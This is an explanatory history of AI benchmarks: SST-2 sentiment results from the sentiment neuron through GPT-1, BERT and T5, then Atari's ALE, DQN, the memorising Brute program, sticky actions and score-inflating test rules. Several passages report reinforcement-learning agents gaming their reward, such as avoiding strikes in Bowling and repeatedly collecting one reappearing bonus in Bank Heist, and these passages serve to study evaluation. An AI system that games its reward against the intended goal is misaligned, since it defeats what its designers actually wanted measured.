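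A year after the sentiment neuron, the best system on SST-2 was still a network pretrained on product reviews. GPT-1, also from OpenAI, could handle a far wider range of tasks but scored slightly lower on SST-2. The benchmark contains only film reviews, and Amazon reviews are excellent preparation for those, though poor preparation for other tasks such as exam questions. GPT-1 would therefore have looked like a small step back to anyone who followed only the SST-2 record.

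Pretraining substantially improved GPT-1's score on SST-2. The same transformer, trained only on the labelled data, scored 84.0%, below the 85.4% that Socher and colleagues had reported in 2013. Radford and colleagues had written in 2017 that it was unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-1 was pretrained on the same kind of books, and after fine-tuning it scored within half a point of the network trained on reviews.

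GPT-1 still doesn't quite count as one system that does many tasks, because the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each dataset. The copy for sentiment could not answer exam questions. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, whereas earlier record-holders had shared only word vectors. In a small experiment without fine-tuning, the researchers classified film reviews by adding the word "very" to the end of each one and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. Performance on this and similar improvised tests rose steadily during pretraining.

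### GLUE, BERT and saturation

By this time, researchers had begun to rank language systems on collections of tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets under a single average score, so SST-2, the sentiment task, counted for only a ninth of the total. The other tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. Some had only a few hundred or a few thousand training examples, so a system would do better if it could apply what it had learned from other data.

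In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, which took the records on both GLUE and SST-2. GPT-1 could use only the words before a given position. For BERT, the researchers selected 15% of the word pieces at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. In "The plot creaks, but the two ___ are a joy", the words after the gap help as much as those before it. BERT also learned to tell whether two passages followed each other in a document. The researchers trained it on a books corpus and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total, and the larger version had 340 million weights. Fine-tuning it for a new task took at most an hour on Google's specialised hardware.

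The larger BERT scored 94.9% on SST-2. The smaller one, which the researchers made the same size as GPT-1 for comparison, scored 93.5%, compared with GPT-1's 91.3%. BERT also trained on more text than GPT-1, so its different training task, predicting words from the context on both sides, may not account for the whole gain.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how much room models had left to improve. They gave non-expert workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then had five workers label each of 500 test sentences. The majority vote agreed with the official SST-2 label 97.8% of the time. When all five workers agreed, their label always matched the official one, so the human errors were all on sentences that people read differently. BERT scored 97.5% on the sentences where the workers were unanimous, so it was still getting some clear cases wrong.

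In October 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reported results for a family of models called T5. The largest, with 11 billion weights, scored 97.5%, and the smallest scored 91.8%, the same as the sentiment neuron's network.

| System | Pretraining text | Accuracy on SST-2 | Errors in 1,821 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review network, 2017 | Amazon reviews | 91.8% | about 149 |
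| OpenAI's sparse network, 2017 | Amazon reviews | 93.2% | about 124 |
| GPT-1, 2018 | Books | 91.3% | about 158 |
| BERT (large), 2018 | Books and Wikipedia | 94.9% | about 93 |
| T5 (11 billion weights), 2019 | Web pages | 97.5% | about 46 |
| Human majority vote, 2019 | | 97.8% on 500 sentences | about 40 at the same rate |

At this point SST-2 was saturated, meaning the top scores were too close to the ceiling to distinguish between systems. The T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 97.4%, classifying about two fewer test sentences correctly than a model almost four times its size. The human score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it was unclear whether T5 was above or below it.

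Systems passed the human estimate on the GLUE average even sooner, in early July 2019, scoring 88.4 against 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder collection that kept only the two most difficult GLUE tasks and dropped SST-2. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that the human estimate had fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE ranking by 2023. They warn against concluding that the systems above it understood language better than people. In SuperGLUE, pay and instructions for the human workers varied widely, and people and systems were often tested on different portions of the data. On SST-2, too, the people labelled 500 sentences while the systems labelled all 1,821.

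### Two readings of the 2017 result

The sentiment neuron was arguably one more narrow record. The researchers picked their training text to suit the test, won by 1.6 points on a small benchmark, and did worse as the material moved away from reviews. Nangia and Bowman's later tests of BERT, fine-tuned on reduced sets of labels, support this reading in one respect. BERT needed 500 labels to reach 88.1% on SST-2 and 1,000 to reach 90.4%, while OpenAI's much smaller network had reached those levels with about 11 and 232. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but much of the network's advantage with few labels probably came from training on reviews rather than from text prediction itself.

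The other reading is that the result was early evidence that predicting text produces reusable abilities. OpenAI conjectured in its post at the time that the discovery of sentiment reflected "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict what comes next. The 91.8% score is weak evidence for this, because a well-designed supervised network might have matched it. Better evidence comes from the accompanying experiments, which showed that a network trained without sentiment labels had stored sentiment in a form that could be used with only a dozen labeled examples, and that the stored value affected what the network wrote. No earlier record on SST-2 had come with evidence of that kind. But the evidence covered only one ability, which almost every line of the training text exercised.

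By 2017, text prediction had produced one reusable feature, but the same network was weak outside reviews. OpenAI's post listed as an open question whether training on broader text would give equally good features for broader tasks. The post also recommended networks that work on several timescales at once, an approach that GPT-1 and BERT did not take. A year later, the GPT-1 paper still described the field as undecided about the best pretraining task, with translation and sentence ordering among the candidates. It was reasonable in 2017 to think that text prediction would produce reusable abilities, but this was only confirmed later, by GPT-1 and BERT.

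In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a range of general language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction, a fixed weighted combination of many units rather than one unit like OpenAI's sentiment neuron. Removing that direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on the Stanford treebank by 76%, in a test without fine-tuning. Removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, because the model had summarized the sentiment of the preceding words there, much as OpenAI's unit had shifted at the end of a sentence. A single direction may still be too simple a description. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares positive and negative versions of the same events to study whether the way sentiment is used changes how a model represents it.

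## The Arcade Learning Environment and the DQN agent, 2012 to 2015

Around 2012, most test problems in reinforcement learning competitions came from the research community. A common one was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In such problems the program usually received a few useful numbers, such as the car's position and speed, and didn't have to work them out from an image. Bellemare and colleagues objected that these problems reflect what researchers already work on, so they made independence one of their three conditions for a good test, along with variety and interest.

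Pong illustrates the benefit of testing on games that researchers did not write. In the versions researchers had written for their own experiments, a game lasted 200 to 1,000 steps. The Atari version can last 10,000 steps, and its paddle responds so irregularly that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 joystick actions. A researcher designing a test for a learning algorithm would probably have left out this irregularity, but Bellemare and colleagues thought such quirks made the games more like real problems.

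### Screen, joystick and score

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is built on Stella, an open-source Atari emulator. For each frame, the agent receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and returns one of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions, including the centre, with pressing or not pressing the button. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the last frame. The console shows 60 frames per second, but the emulator can run up to 100 times faster, so an agent that chooses its moves quickly enough can play up to 100 minutes of a game in one minute.

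Using the score as the reward means nobody has to judge how well the agent is playing, but the score is not always a good measure of play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. In Tennis, several of the first learning agents scored lower than they would have by never serving, which loses no points.

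### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

Every learning program has settings that researchers choose by hand, such as how fast the weights change and how often the agent experiments. If they choose the settings that work best on a set of games, the scores on those games will overstate how well the method would do on others. Bellemare and colleagues therefore chose all these settings using five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For the test games, they started with Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari titles. They kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed, then drew 50 of these at random.

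On each game, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes. The researchers then switched learning off and averaged its score over 500 more episodes. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times per game.

All five agents used Sarsa, an established learning algorithm, and estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of features that the researchers had designed. They differed only in these features. The simplest version recorded which colours appeared in each tile of a coarse grid, and BASS added pairs of these observations. Another ignored the screen and read the console's 1,024 bits of memory. DISCO tried to find objects by removing the background and sorting the remaining shapes into classes, such as the cars and the chicken in Freeway. It then gave the agent each object's position and velocity.

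On 40 of the 55 games, learning agents beat simple baselines such as random play or repeating a single action. No version was best everywhere. DISCO was the method whose performance dropped sharply on held-back games, and the drop is visible in these five that Bellemare and colleagues singled out:

| Game | Used for | DISCO | Best other version | DISCO as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Tuning | 755 | 987 | 76% |
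| Seaquest | Tuning | 422 | 665 | 63% |
| H.E.R.O. | Testing | 2,720 | 6,459 | 42% |
| Boxing | Testing | 12 | 44 | 27% |
| Zaxxon | Testing | 70 | 3,365 | 2% |

Across all the games, DISCO was significantly better than BASS on 5 and significantly worse on 48. On the tuning games alone, DISCO might have looked like a slightly weaker method with room to improve.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested search programs, which could save the emulator's state, try out moves and go back. One scored 290,700 on Asterix, almost 300 times as much as the best learner, though it needed about 15 seconds to choose each move. An Atari score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the program had access to.

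Later researchers did not apply the split of games consistently. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, some chose their settings using the entire suite of games, and a few tuned them for each game separately. A score from game-by-game tuning is weak evidence of how the method would do on an unfamiliar game, which the split was designed to measure.

### How DQN learns a game

Most Atari agents before DQN used weighted sums of hand-designed features because neural networks had a poor reputation in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon had used a neural network to learn backgammon at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Other researchers showed that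 combining a neural network with Q-learning, the algorithm that DQN uses, could make the value estimates diverge.

Mnih and colleagues got the combination to work on seven games in 2013. In February 2015 they published a more stable version in *Nature*, with results on 49 games. That paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, describes the version that most people mean by DQN.

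A single image of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so DQN receives a stack of the last four images it has processed. The program converts each image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and repeats it on the frames in between. Atari games draw some objects only on every other frame, so the program also merges each image with the frame before it. The 2013 version lacked this step, and the lasers in Space Invaders were invisible to the agent because they blinked in time with its sampling. The researchers therefore sampled every third frame in that game, which was the only setting they changed between games.

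The stack goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the images much as Kim's network slid them along a sentence. The network has three layers of filters, followed by a layer of 512 units and one output for each action available in the game, with about 1.5 million weights in total. Nobody programs in what a ball or a paddle looks like, so the filters must learn to detect useful features through training.

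Each output is an estimate of Q(s, a), the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes acts at random so that it tries other moves. The share of random actions starts at 100% and falls to 10% over the first million frames.

The training data contain no correct values of Q, so the program constructs approximate ones from its own later estimates. Suppose the agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The target for Q(s, a) is

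y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, γ is 0.99, and θ⁻ is a slightly outdated copy of the network's weights. Training adjusts the current weights θ to reduce the squared error

(y − Q(s, a; θ))²

A move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move that follows. Suppose the network values "left" at 2.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best next action is estimated at 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate for "left" slightly. Situations that lead to this one will then get higher targets. Over many updates, credit for a brick can spread back to the moves that sent the ball toward it. If the game ends after the move, the target is just the reward, r.

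Three additions make this procedure work with a large network:

- **Replay memory.** Consecutive images are nearly identical, and the data shift whenever the agent's habits change. DQN therefore stores its last million experiences and trains on random batches of 32, which mix recent play with much older play. Each experience can also contribute to many updates.
- **Target network.** Raising the estimate for one situation often raises it for the next one as well, because the two look alike. That raises the target, which raises the estimate again. DQN computes its targets with a copy of the network that stays fixed for 10,000 steps before the program refreshes it, and the delay makes runaway growth much less likely. The 2013 version had no separate copy.
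- **Clipped rewards.** Points come in ones in Pong and in thousands in some other games, so no single learning rate would suit all the raw scores. During training, every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. The cost is that the agent can't learn to prefer a 200-point target to a 10-point one, which Mnih and colleagues acknowledge could hurt its play.

Scores fell when the researchers disabled the replay memory, the target network or the convolutional layers in shorter training runs. Google Research reported a "severe deterioration" without the replay memory. Replay, Q-learning and convolutional networks all existed before DQN, which contributed a way of combining them that trained stably on raw images.

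As in 2013, DQN used the same design and settings for every game. Only the trained weights and the number of outputs differed, the latter because games allow different numbers of actions. Each game's network trained on 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. The researchers had chosen the settings in an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them fixed for the other 44. Besides the screen, the score and the number of available actions, DQN received the number of lives left in games with several lives. During training, losing a life counted as the end of an episode.

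### Scores relative to a human

A score of 400 is excellent in Breakout and almost worthless in Video Pinball, so an average of raw scores over many games would mean little. Bellemare and colleagues had suggested rescaling each game's scores to a range between a low and a high reference score. They considered using human players as a reference but pointed out that people often don't play to maximise their score and bring knowledge that a program lacks. Mnih and colleagues used random play as the low reference and a person as the high one:

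human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, a later paper by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), also lists the 2015 scores in its appendix. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards to fetch a key before scoring anything, random play and DQN both scored 0 and the human scored 4,366.7, so DQN's normalised score is 0 / 4,366.7, or 0%.

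| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −2.5 | 143% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

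The percentages depend heavily on the gap between the human's score and that of random play. In Video Pinball, the human scored only 6% more than random play, and dividing by that small gap gives DQN 2,539%. Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout together contribute almost half of DQN's mean score of 241% over 49 games, and without them the mean would be about 136%. The median, 93.5%, is less sensitive to such outliers. In Tennis, DQN reached 143% while losing, because the human lost by more. An agent that never served would finish on 0, or about 160% of the human level.

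The human scores came from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as DQN at normal speed, without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. Test conditions were therefore similar for both, but DQN had trained on 38 days of play per game.

Grace (2020) inferred in *Atari early* that the testers were probably not top players, because a quick search for a few of the games found higher human scores online. The five-minute limit also lowered the baseline in games where a skilled player can survive much longer. Van Hasselt and colleagues list human scores from a different test, in which episodes lasted up to 30 minutes and began at various points within a game. Humans scored 36,517 in Asteroids, compared with 13,157 under the five-minute limit, and 40,426 in Seaquest,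 compared with 20,182.

The choice of human player mattered even more. For the ALE paper, Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played an Atari game and who averaged 620 points in Asterix. All five of their learning agents beat that score in 2012. The professional tester averaged 8,503 in the same game, so DQN's 6,012 was only 70% on the normalised scale. DeepMind's own baselines also changed between papers. In 2013 its human expert scored 3,690 in Space Invaders, more than twice the 2015 figure. Against the 2013 expert, DQN's 121% in that game would have been about 52%. In Pong the change worked against DQN, because the human score rose from −3 to 9.3.

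### The 2015 claim and its reception

The 2013 version of DQN had beaten a human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, three of its seven games. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and scored more than 75% of the human level, their threshold for "human-level" play, on 29. With a threshold of 100%, the count falls to 23, just under half of the games. Leaving out the five games used for tuning makes little difference, as DQN passed 75% on 25 of the other 44.

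DQN did well on many kinds of games, including boxing, car racing and side-scrolling shooters. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce behind it and destroy bricks from above. It did worst on games that require a long sequence of steps before the reward. It scored under 10% on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Gravitar, Frostbite and Asteroids. The average score hides these differences, and "human-level" is a poor description of an agent that plays some games many times better than the tester and others hardly better than at random.

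The comparison with earlier methods is stronger evidence than the comparison with people, because it doesn't depend on who the tester was. The earlier agents also had more help, since their designers had removed the backgrounds and treated each colour as a separate input, which often comes close to labelling the objects. But this comparison doesn't show that a deep network was necessary for such scores. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that a later agent with hand-designed features and a simple weighted sum performed comparably to DQN on several games. DQN's advantage was that it learned its features, so researchers did not have to design them.

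Van Hasselt and colleagues soon found a flaw in the learning rule. The target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is likely to be too high. If m actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will be too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.89 for the full set of 18 actions. They found overestimates in all 49 games, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the scores dropped during training just as the estimates began to climb. To correct this, they had the current network choose the best next action and the older copy estimate its value. With every other setting unchanged, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

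Google had bought DeepMind more than a year before the Nature paper. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, a report by the news agency AFP from January 27, 2014, put the undisclosed price at between $400 million and $500 million. The purchase came weeks after the paper on seven games, so the 49-game result can't have prompted it. Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* attributed the purchase to results like these. TechRadar's *Google buys AI start-up DeepMind* instead cited a report that Google had wanted the company's staff. Both explanations could be true, because the Atari work showed what the staff could do.

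In its 2015 announcement, Google Research suggested that this kind of technology might one day let users ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and hoped that similar algorithms would help in climate science and medicine. The Atari results offered little support for the travel example, which requires language and has no score that rises as the plan improves. Discover predicted that deep learning of this kind would probably reach Google's search results within a few years.

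By 2017, hundreds of papers had used the ALE, and many of them built on DQN. *Learning to Play* still treats learning joystick actions directly from pixels as a major achievement.

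## The Brute program and how test rules changed Atari scores

A program called the Brute got high Atari scores without analysing the screen, so a high score did not necessarily mean that an agent had learned to react to the screen. The Brute repeated sequences of moves that had worked before, which was possible because a game in the original ALE always unfolded the same way if the player made the same moves.

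### Why the games repeated exactly

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of random numbers. According to *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), a typical game instead computed a random-looking series of numbers from a starting value fixed in the cartridge, and moved one step along the series on every frame, including during the title screen. People rarely wait exactly the same number of frames before they start, so the enemies in River Raid, for example, usually moved differently each time.

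A computer-controlled player doesn't add this variation. The ALE also started every game from an identical state, and its code removed the small differences that a reset can leave in the console's memory and timers. An agent could therefore do well by memorising one good sequence of joystick moves, which researchers call an open-loop policy. A closed-loop policy chooses each move based on the current situation. Most real problems require a closed-loop policy, because situations outside an emulator rarely repeat exactly.

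### How the Brute played

Bellemare and colleagues first described the Brute, briefly, in 2015, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues described it fully in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The program stores its experience as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node represents the complete history of actions and images up to that point. In a deterministic game the actions determine the images, so a node can be identified by its list of actions alone.

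After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the end of the game and updates the value of every action it took:

value(h, a) = r + γ max value(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and h′ is the resulting longer history. The maximum is over the next actions b, and any action the program has never tried at that point counts as −∞. This looks like DQN's target, but DQN has to estimate values for situations it has never seen. The Brute needs to try each action only once, because the same action will have the same result next time. It can collect the same rewards again by replaying its moves, so its values are guaranteed minimums.

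Suppose the best game so far earned 200 points, and a random move near the end of the next game leads to a score of 260. The values along the new path rise, and the Brute follows that path from then on, with an occasional random move that might find a higher score. It makes fewer random moves in parts of the tree it has visited often, so it keeps the opening that worked and makes most of its random moves later in the game.

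The Atari benchmark was meant to test general competence. Under the protocol that Bellemare and colleagues used in 2015, however, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, even though it could not apply anything it had learned to a new situation.

### Sticky actions

Hausknecht and Stone looked for a way to disrupt memorised play without making the games harder for other agents. They tested two agents with evolved networks. One had evolved on fully deterministic games and tended to memorise, while the other had evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames. A random wait of up to 499 frames at the start of each game hurt both agents. Replacing 0.5% of actions with random ones was enough to disrupt the memorising agent. Occasionally repeating the previous action disrupted that agent just as much and had very little effect on the other.

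Machado and colleagues built a similar rule, which they named sticky actions, into a new version of the ALE. If the agent chooses action aₜ at frame t, the emulator executes

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed on the frame before. They recommended setting ς to 0.25. A new action then arrives k frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25ᵏ, which gives an average delay of a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second. A person would hardly notice this. But the chance that the first 20 changes of action in a memorised sequence all arrive on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, and one late move can leave the Brute with a history it has never seen.

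To test the rule, Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and an agent with hand-designed features on the five original tuning games, with and without sticky actions. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 episodes. The random-play scores in the table come from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

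| Game | Random play | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 269 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 414 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it scored about the same as random play in all five games. DQN's score fell 11% on Asterix, which is within the normal variation between its runs, and changed by less than 3% on the other games. The scores of the agent with hand-designed features fell by up to 19%. The Brute did badly on Freeway even without sticky actions, probably because random play almost never gets the chicken across the road, so the Brute had few successes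 to repeat.

DQN did not need to memorise to score well on these games. The experiment doesn't fully establish how earlier DQN agents played, because Machado and colleagues trained new agents with sticky actions and did not test agents trained without sticky actions under the same delays. As a safeguard, the 2015 DQN tests began each game with a random number of idle frames. Machado and colleagues considered this too weak because the game is still deterministic after the start, and methods like the Brute still do well. They also rejected fully random actions because a single wrong jump in Q*bert can send the character off the edge of a pyramid.

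### Other rules that moved scores

Atari papers differed in many other test rules, but researchers often compared their scores anyway. Rerunning someone else's agent took a lot of computing time. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, training on one game took about a week on one graphics processor, so all 61 games took more than a year of processor time.

Many later researchers followed Mnih and colleagues in ending a training episode whenever the agent lost a life. This can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it relies on game-specific information, and Machado and colleagues cite evidence that it sometimes lowers scores. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. However, in many games the player must press a certain button to continue after losing a life, and an agent that hasn't learned this can get stuck for a long time.

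Researchers also often gave the agent only the actions that have an effect in a given game, instead of all 18. The agent then has less to learn, and it benefits from knowledge of the game that a general agent would have to discover for itself. For some games, the reduced set differed between versions of the software, which caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce a published result on Breakout.

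Reported results also depended on which point in training the score came from. Mnih and colleagues tested DQN at regular intervals during training and reported results for the best version, which hides any later decline. When Machado and colleagues retrained DQN on 60 games and recorded its scores after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, the score at 200 million was the highest in only 35 games. On Asterix, the average score fell from 3,423 at 100 million frames to 2,867 at 200 million.

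When a paper reports an agent's highest test score without testing that version again, luck inflates the figure. If an agent's ability never changed over 50 independent tests, its best score would be about 2.2 standard deviations above its true average. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) still reported the maximum over training for DeepMind's agent, but averaged scores over six runs before taking the maximum, which reduces the effect. Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average of the last 100 training episodes instead.

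Tuning an agent separately for each game can also raise its scores considerably. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that an earlier agent, R2D2, beat the human tester in Skiing, where previous agents had failed, when they set γ, the discount on future rewards, to 0.9999. The same value made R2D2 very unstable across the full set of games. A researcher who chose γ game by game could report the Skiing result without lowering the scores in other games.

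Machado and colleagues stopped each game after five minutes, while most other recent papers allowed 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and is about six times higher after 30 minutes than after five. Strong agents also finish with nearly identical scores because they all reach the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues think one published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, is impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

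They also found that the score in Asterix rolls over at one million, which the emulator reports as a loss of a million points. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with a lower score than a weaker agent.

### Rainbow under stricter rules

Toromanoff and colleagues combined the recommendations of Machado and colleagues with their own in a standard protocol called SABER. It requires sticky actions, gives the agent all 18 actions and no information about lives, and uses average scores from training. Sticky actions apply during training as well as testing, whereas Go-Explore, an agent for hard games, had been trained without randomness. A game can run for up to 100 hours, which is effectively no limit, but it ends after five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule was necessary because a bug could keep Battle Zone from ending, even after 20 hours of random actions.

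They also replaced DeepMind's professional games tester with the best human scores on record, which they took from the website Twin Galaxies for 58 of the 61 games. On their scale, random play is still 0%, but the world record is 100%. On the usual scale, where the tester is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Applying both scales to DQN's 2015 scores gives very different impressions of the same play:

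| Game | DQN | World record | DQN relative to tester | DQN relative to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 42,684 | 89,218,328 | 2,539% | 0.03% |
| Boxing | 71.8 | 100 | 1,708% | 72% |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 864 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 621,535 | 121% | 0.3% |
| Q*bert | 10,596 | 2,400,000 | 78% | 0.4% |

Toromanoff and colleagues then tested Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, including van Hasselt and colleagues' correction for overestimated values. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% of the world record. When they retrained it under the rules of Machado and colleagues, with a 30-minute limit, the median was 2.61%. The mean fell from 24.1% to 17.1%, and the number of games in which Rainbow beat the record fell from two to one.

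The median dropped by 1.59 points, almost as much as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules. Someone comparing scores from papers with different rules could easily mistake a change of rules for several years of research, or miss real progress. The experiment changed several rules at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Most games had only one training run, but on the 14 games with five runs, the median varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

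The time limit had a smaller effect. Toromanoff and colleagues measured it for Rainbow and for their own variant, Rainbow-IQN, which uses a newer method for predicting the whole range of possible returns rather than just the average.

| Agent | Median, 5 minutes | Median, 30 minutes | Median, no limit | Records beaten, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% | 4 |

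Rainbow has the same median score with a 30-minute limit per game as Rainbow-IQN has with a five-minute limit, so a paper that compared them under those limits would have found no improvement from the newer agent.

In half of the games, even the better agent got only about 3% of the way from random play to the best human score. Toromanoff and colleagues traced some failures to the clipped rewards that these agents inherited from DQN. In Bowling, a run of ten strikes ends in a single 300-point reward, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Bank Heist, the agent found that bonuses reappear when the level changes, and it collected the same one until time ran out. In River Raid, agents shot fuel containers for points and soon died, because they lacked a human player's prior knowledge of what fuel is for and had not learned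 that picking it up lets them play longer.

### The case for the tester baseline

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do, but defended them as a guide to "reasonable performance" across the 57 games on which they tested Agent57. DeepMind's announcement of the agent, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), likewise treats reaching the human score as doing "sufficiently well" on a task. An agent that reaches it in every game has shown broad ability, even if experts could score higher.

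This is a fair reply to part of the criticism. A world record is the best result anyone has achieved, sometimes after hours of continuous play, while an agent's score is an average over many games. SABER classes anything below 1% of the record as "failing", which would include DQN's play in Space Invaders even though DQN beat the tester there. The tester also did well in at least one game, Skiing, with a score 92% of the way from random play to the best possible result.

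The reply supports the claim that an agent plays about as well as a professional tester with two hours of practice. It doesn't support "superhuman", the word MIT Technology Review used for Agent57, if readers take that to mean better than the best people. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculated that Agent57 averaged 125.92% of the world record, but a few enormous scores can produce such a mean, such as the roughly 795% it reached in Assault. In the results table of *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), Agent57 beat the record in only three of the first ten games alphabetically: Alien, Assault and Battle Zone. One of the seven misses, Asterix, means little because the record is exactly 1,000,000, the point at which the score rolls over, and Agent57 averaged 991,384.

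## Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 and the last hard Atari games, 2015 to 2020

Average Atari scores rose steadily after DQN, but new agents kept failing at the same few games. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues announced Agent57 in 2020, they listed four at which deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, an agent has to explore a great deal before it finds any reward. In Solaris and Skiing, the feedback comes so late that it is hard to tell which moves led to it.

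### Why DQN scored nothing

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 connected rooms full of traps, and the player earns points for actions such as collecting keys and opening doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play.

DQN explores by replacing some of its moves with random ones. This works in Space Invaders, where a random shot often hits something. But if reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge took ten decisions, each with one right choice out of 18, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The actual odds are better because many routes lead to the key. Burda and colleagues report that random play finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

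DQN trained for about 50 million steps per game, so it may well have picked up the key a few times, but its design made it hard to learn from such rare events. It used each stored experience only about eight times before discarding it, and it discounted distant rewards heavily. With γ at 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for about 5% of its value (0.99³⁰⁰), compared with 74% at 0.999. Later agents reliably scored about 2,500 without any special exploration method, so the game's difficulty only partly explains DQN's score of zero.

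### Rewards for novelty

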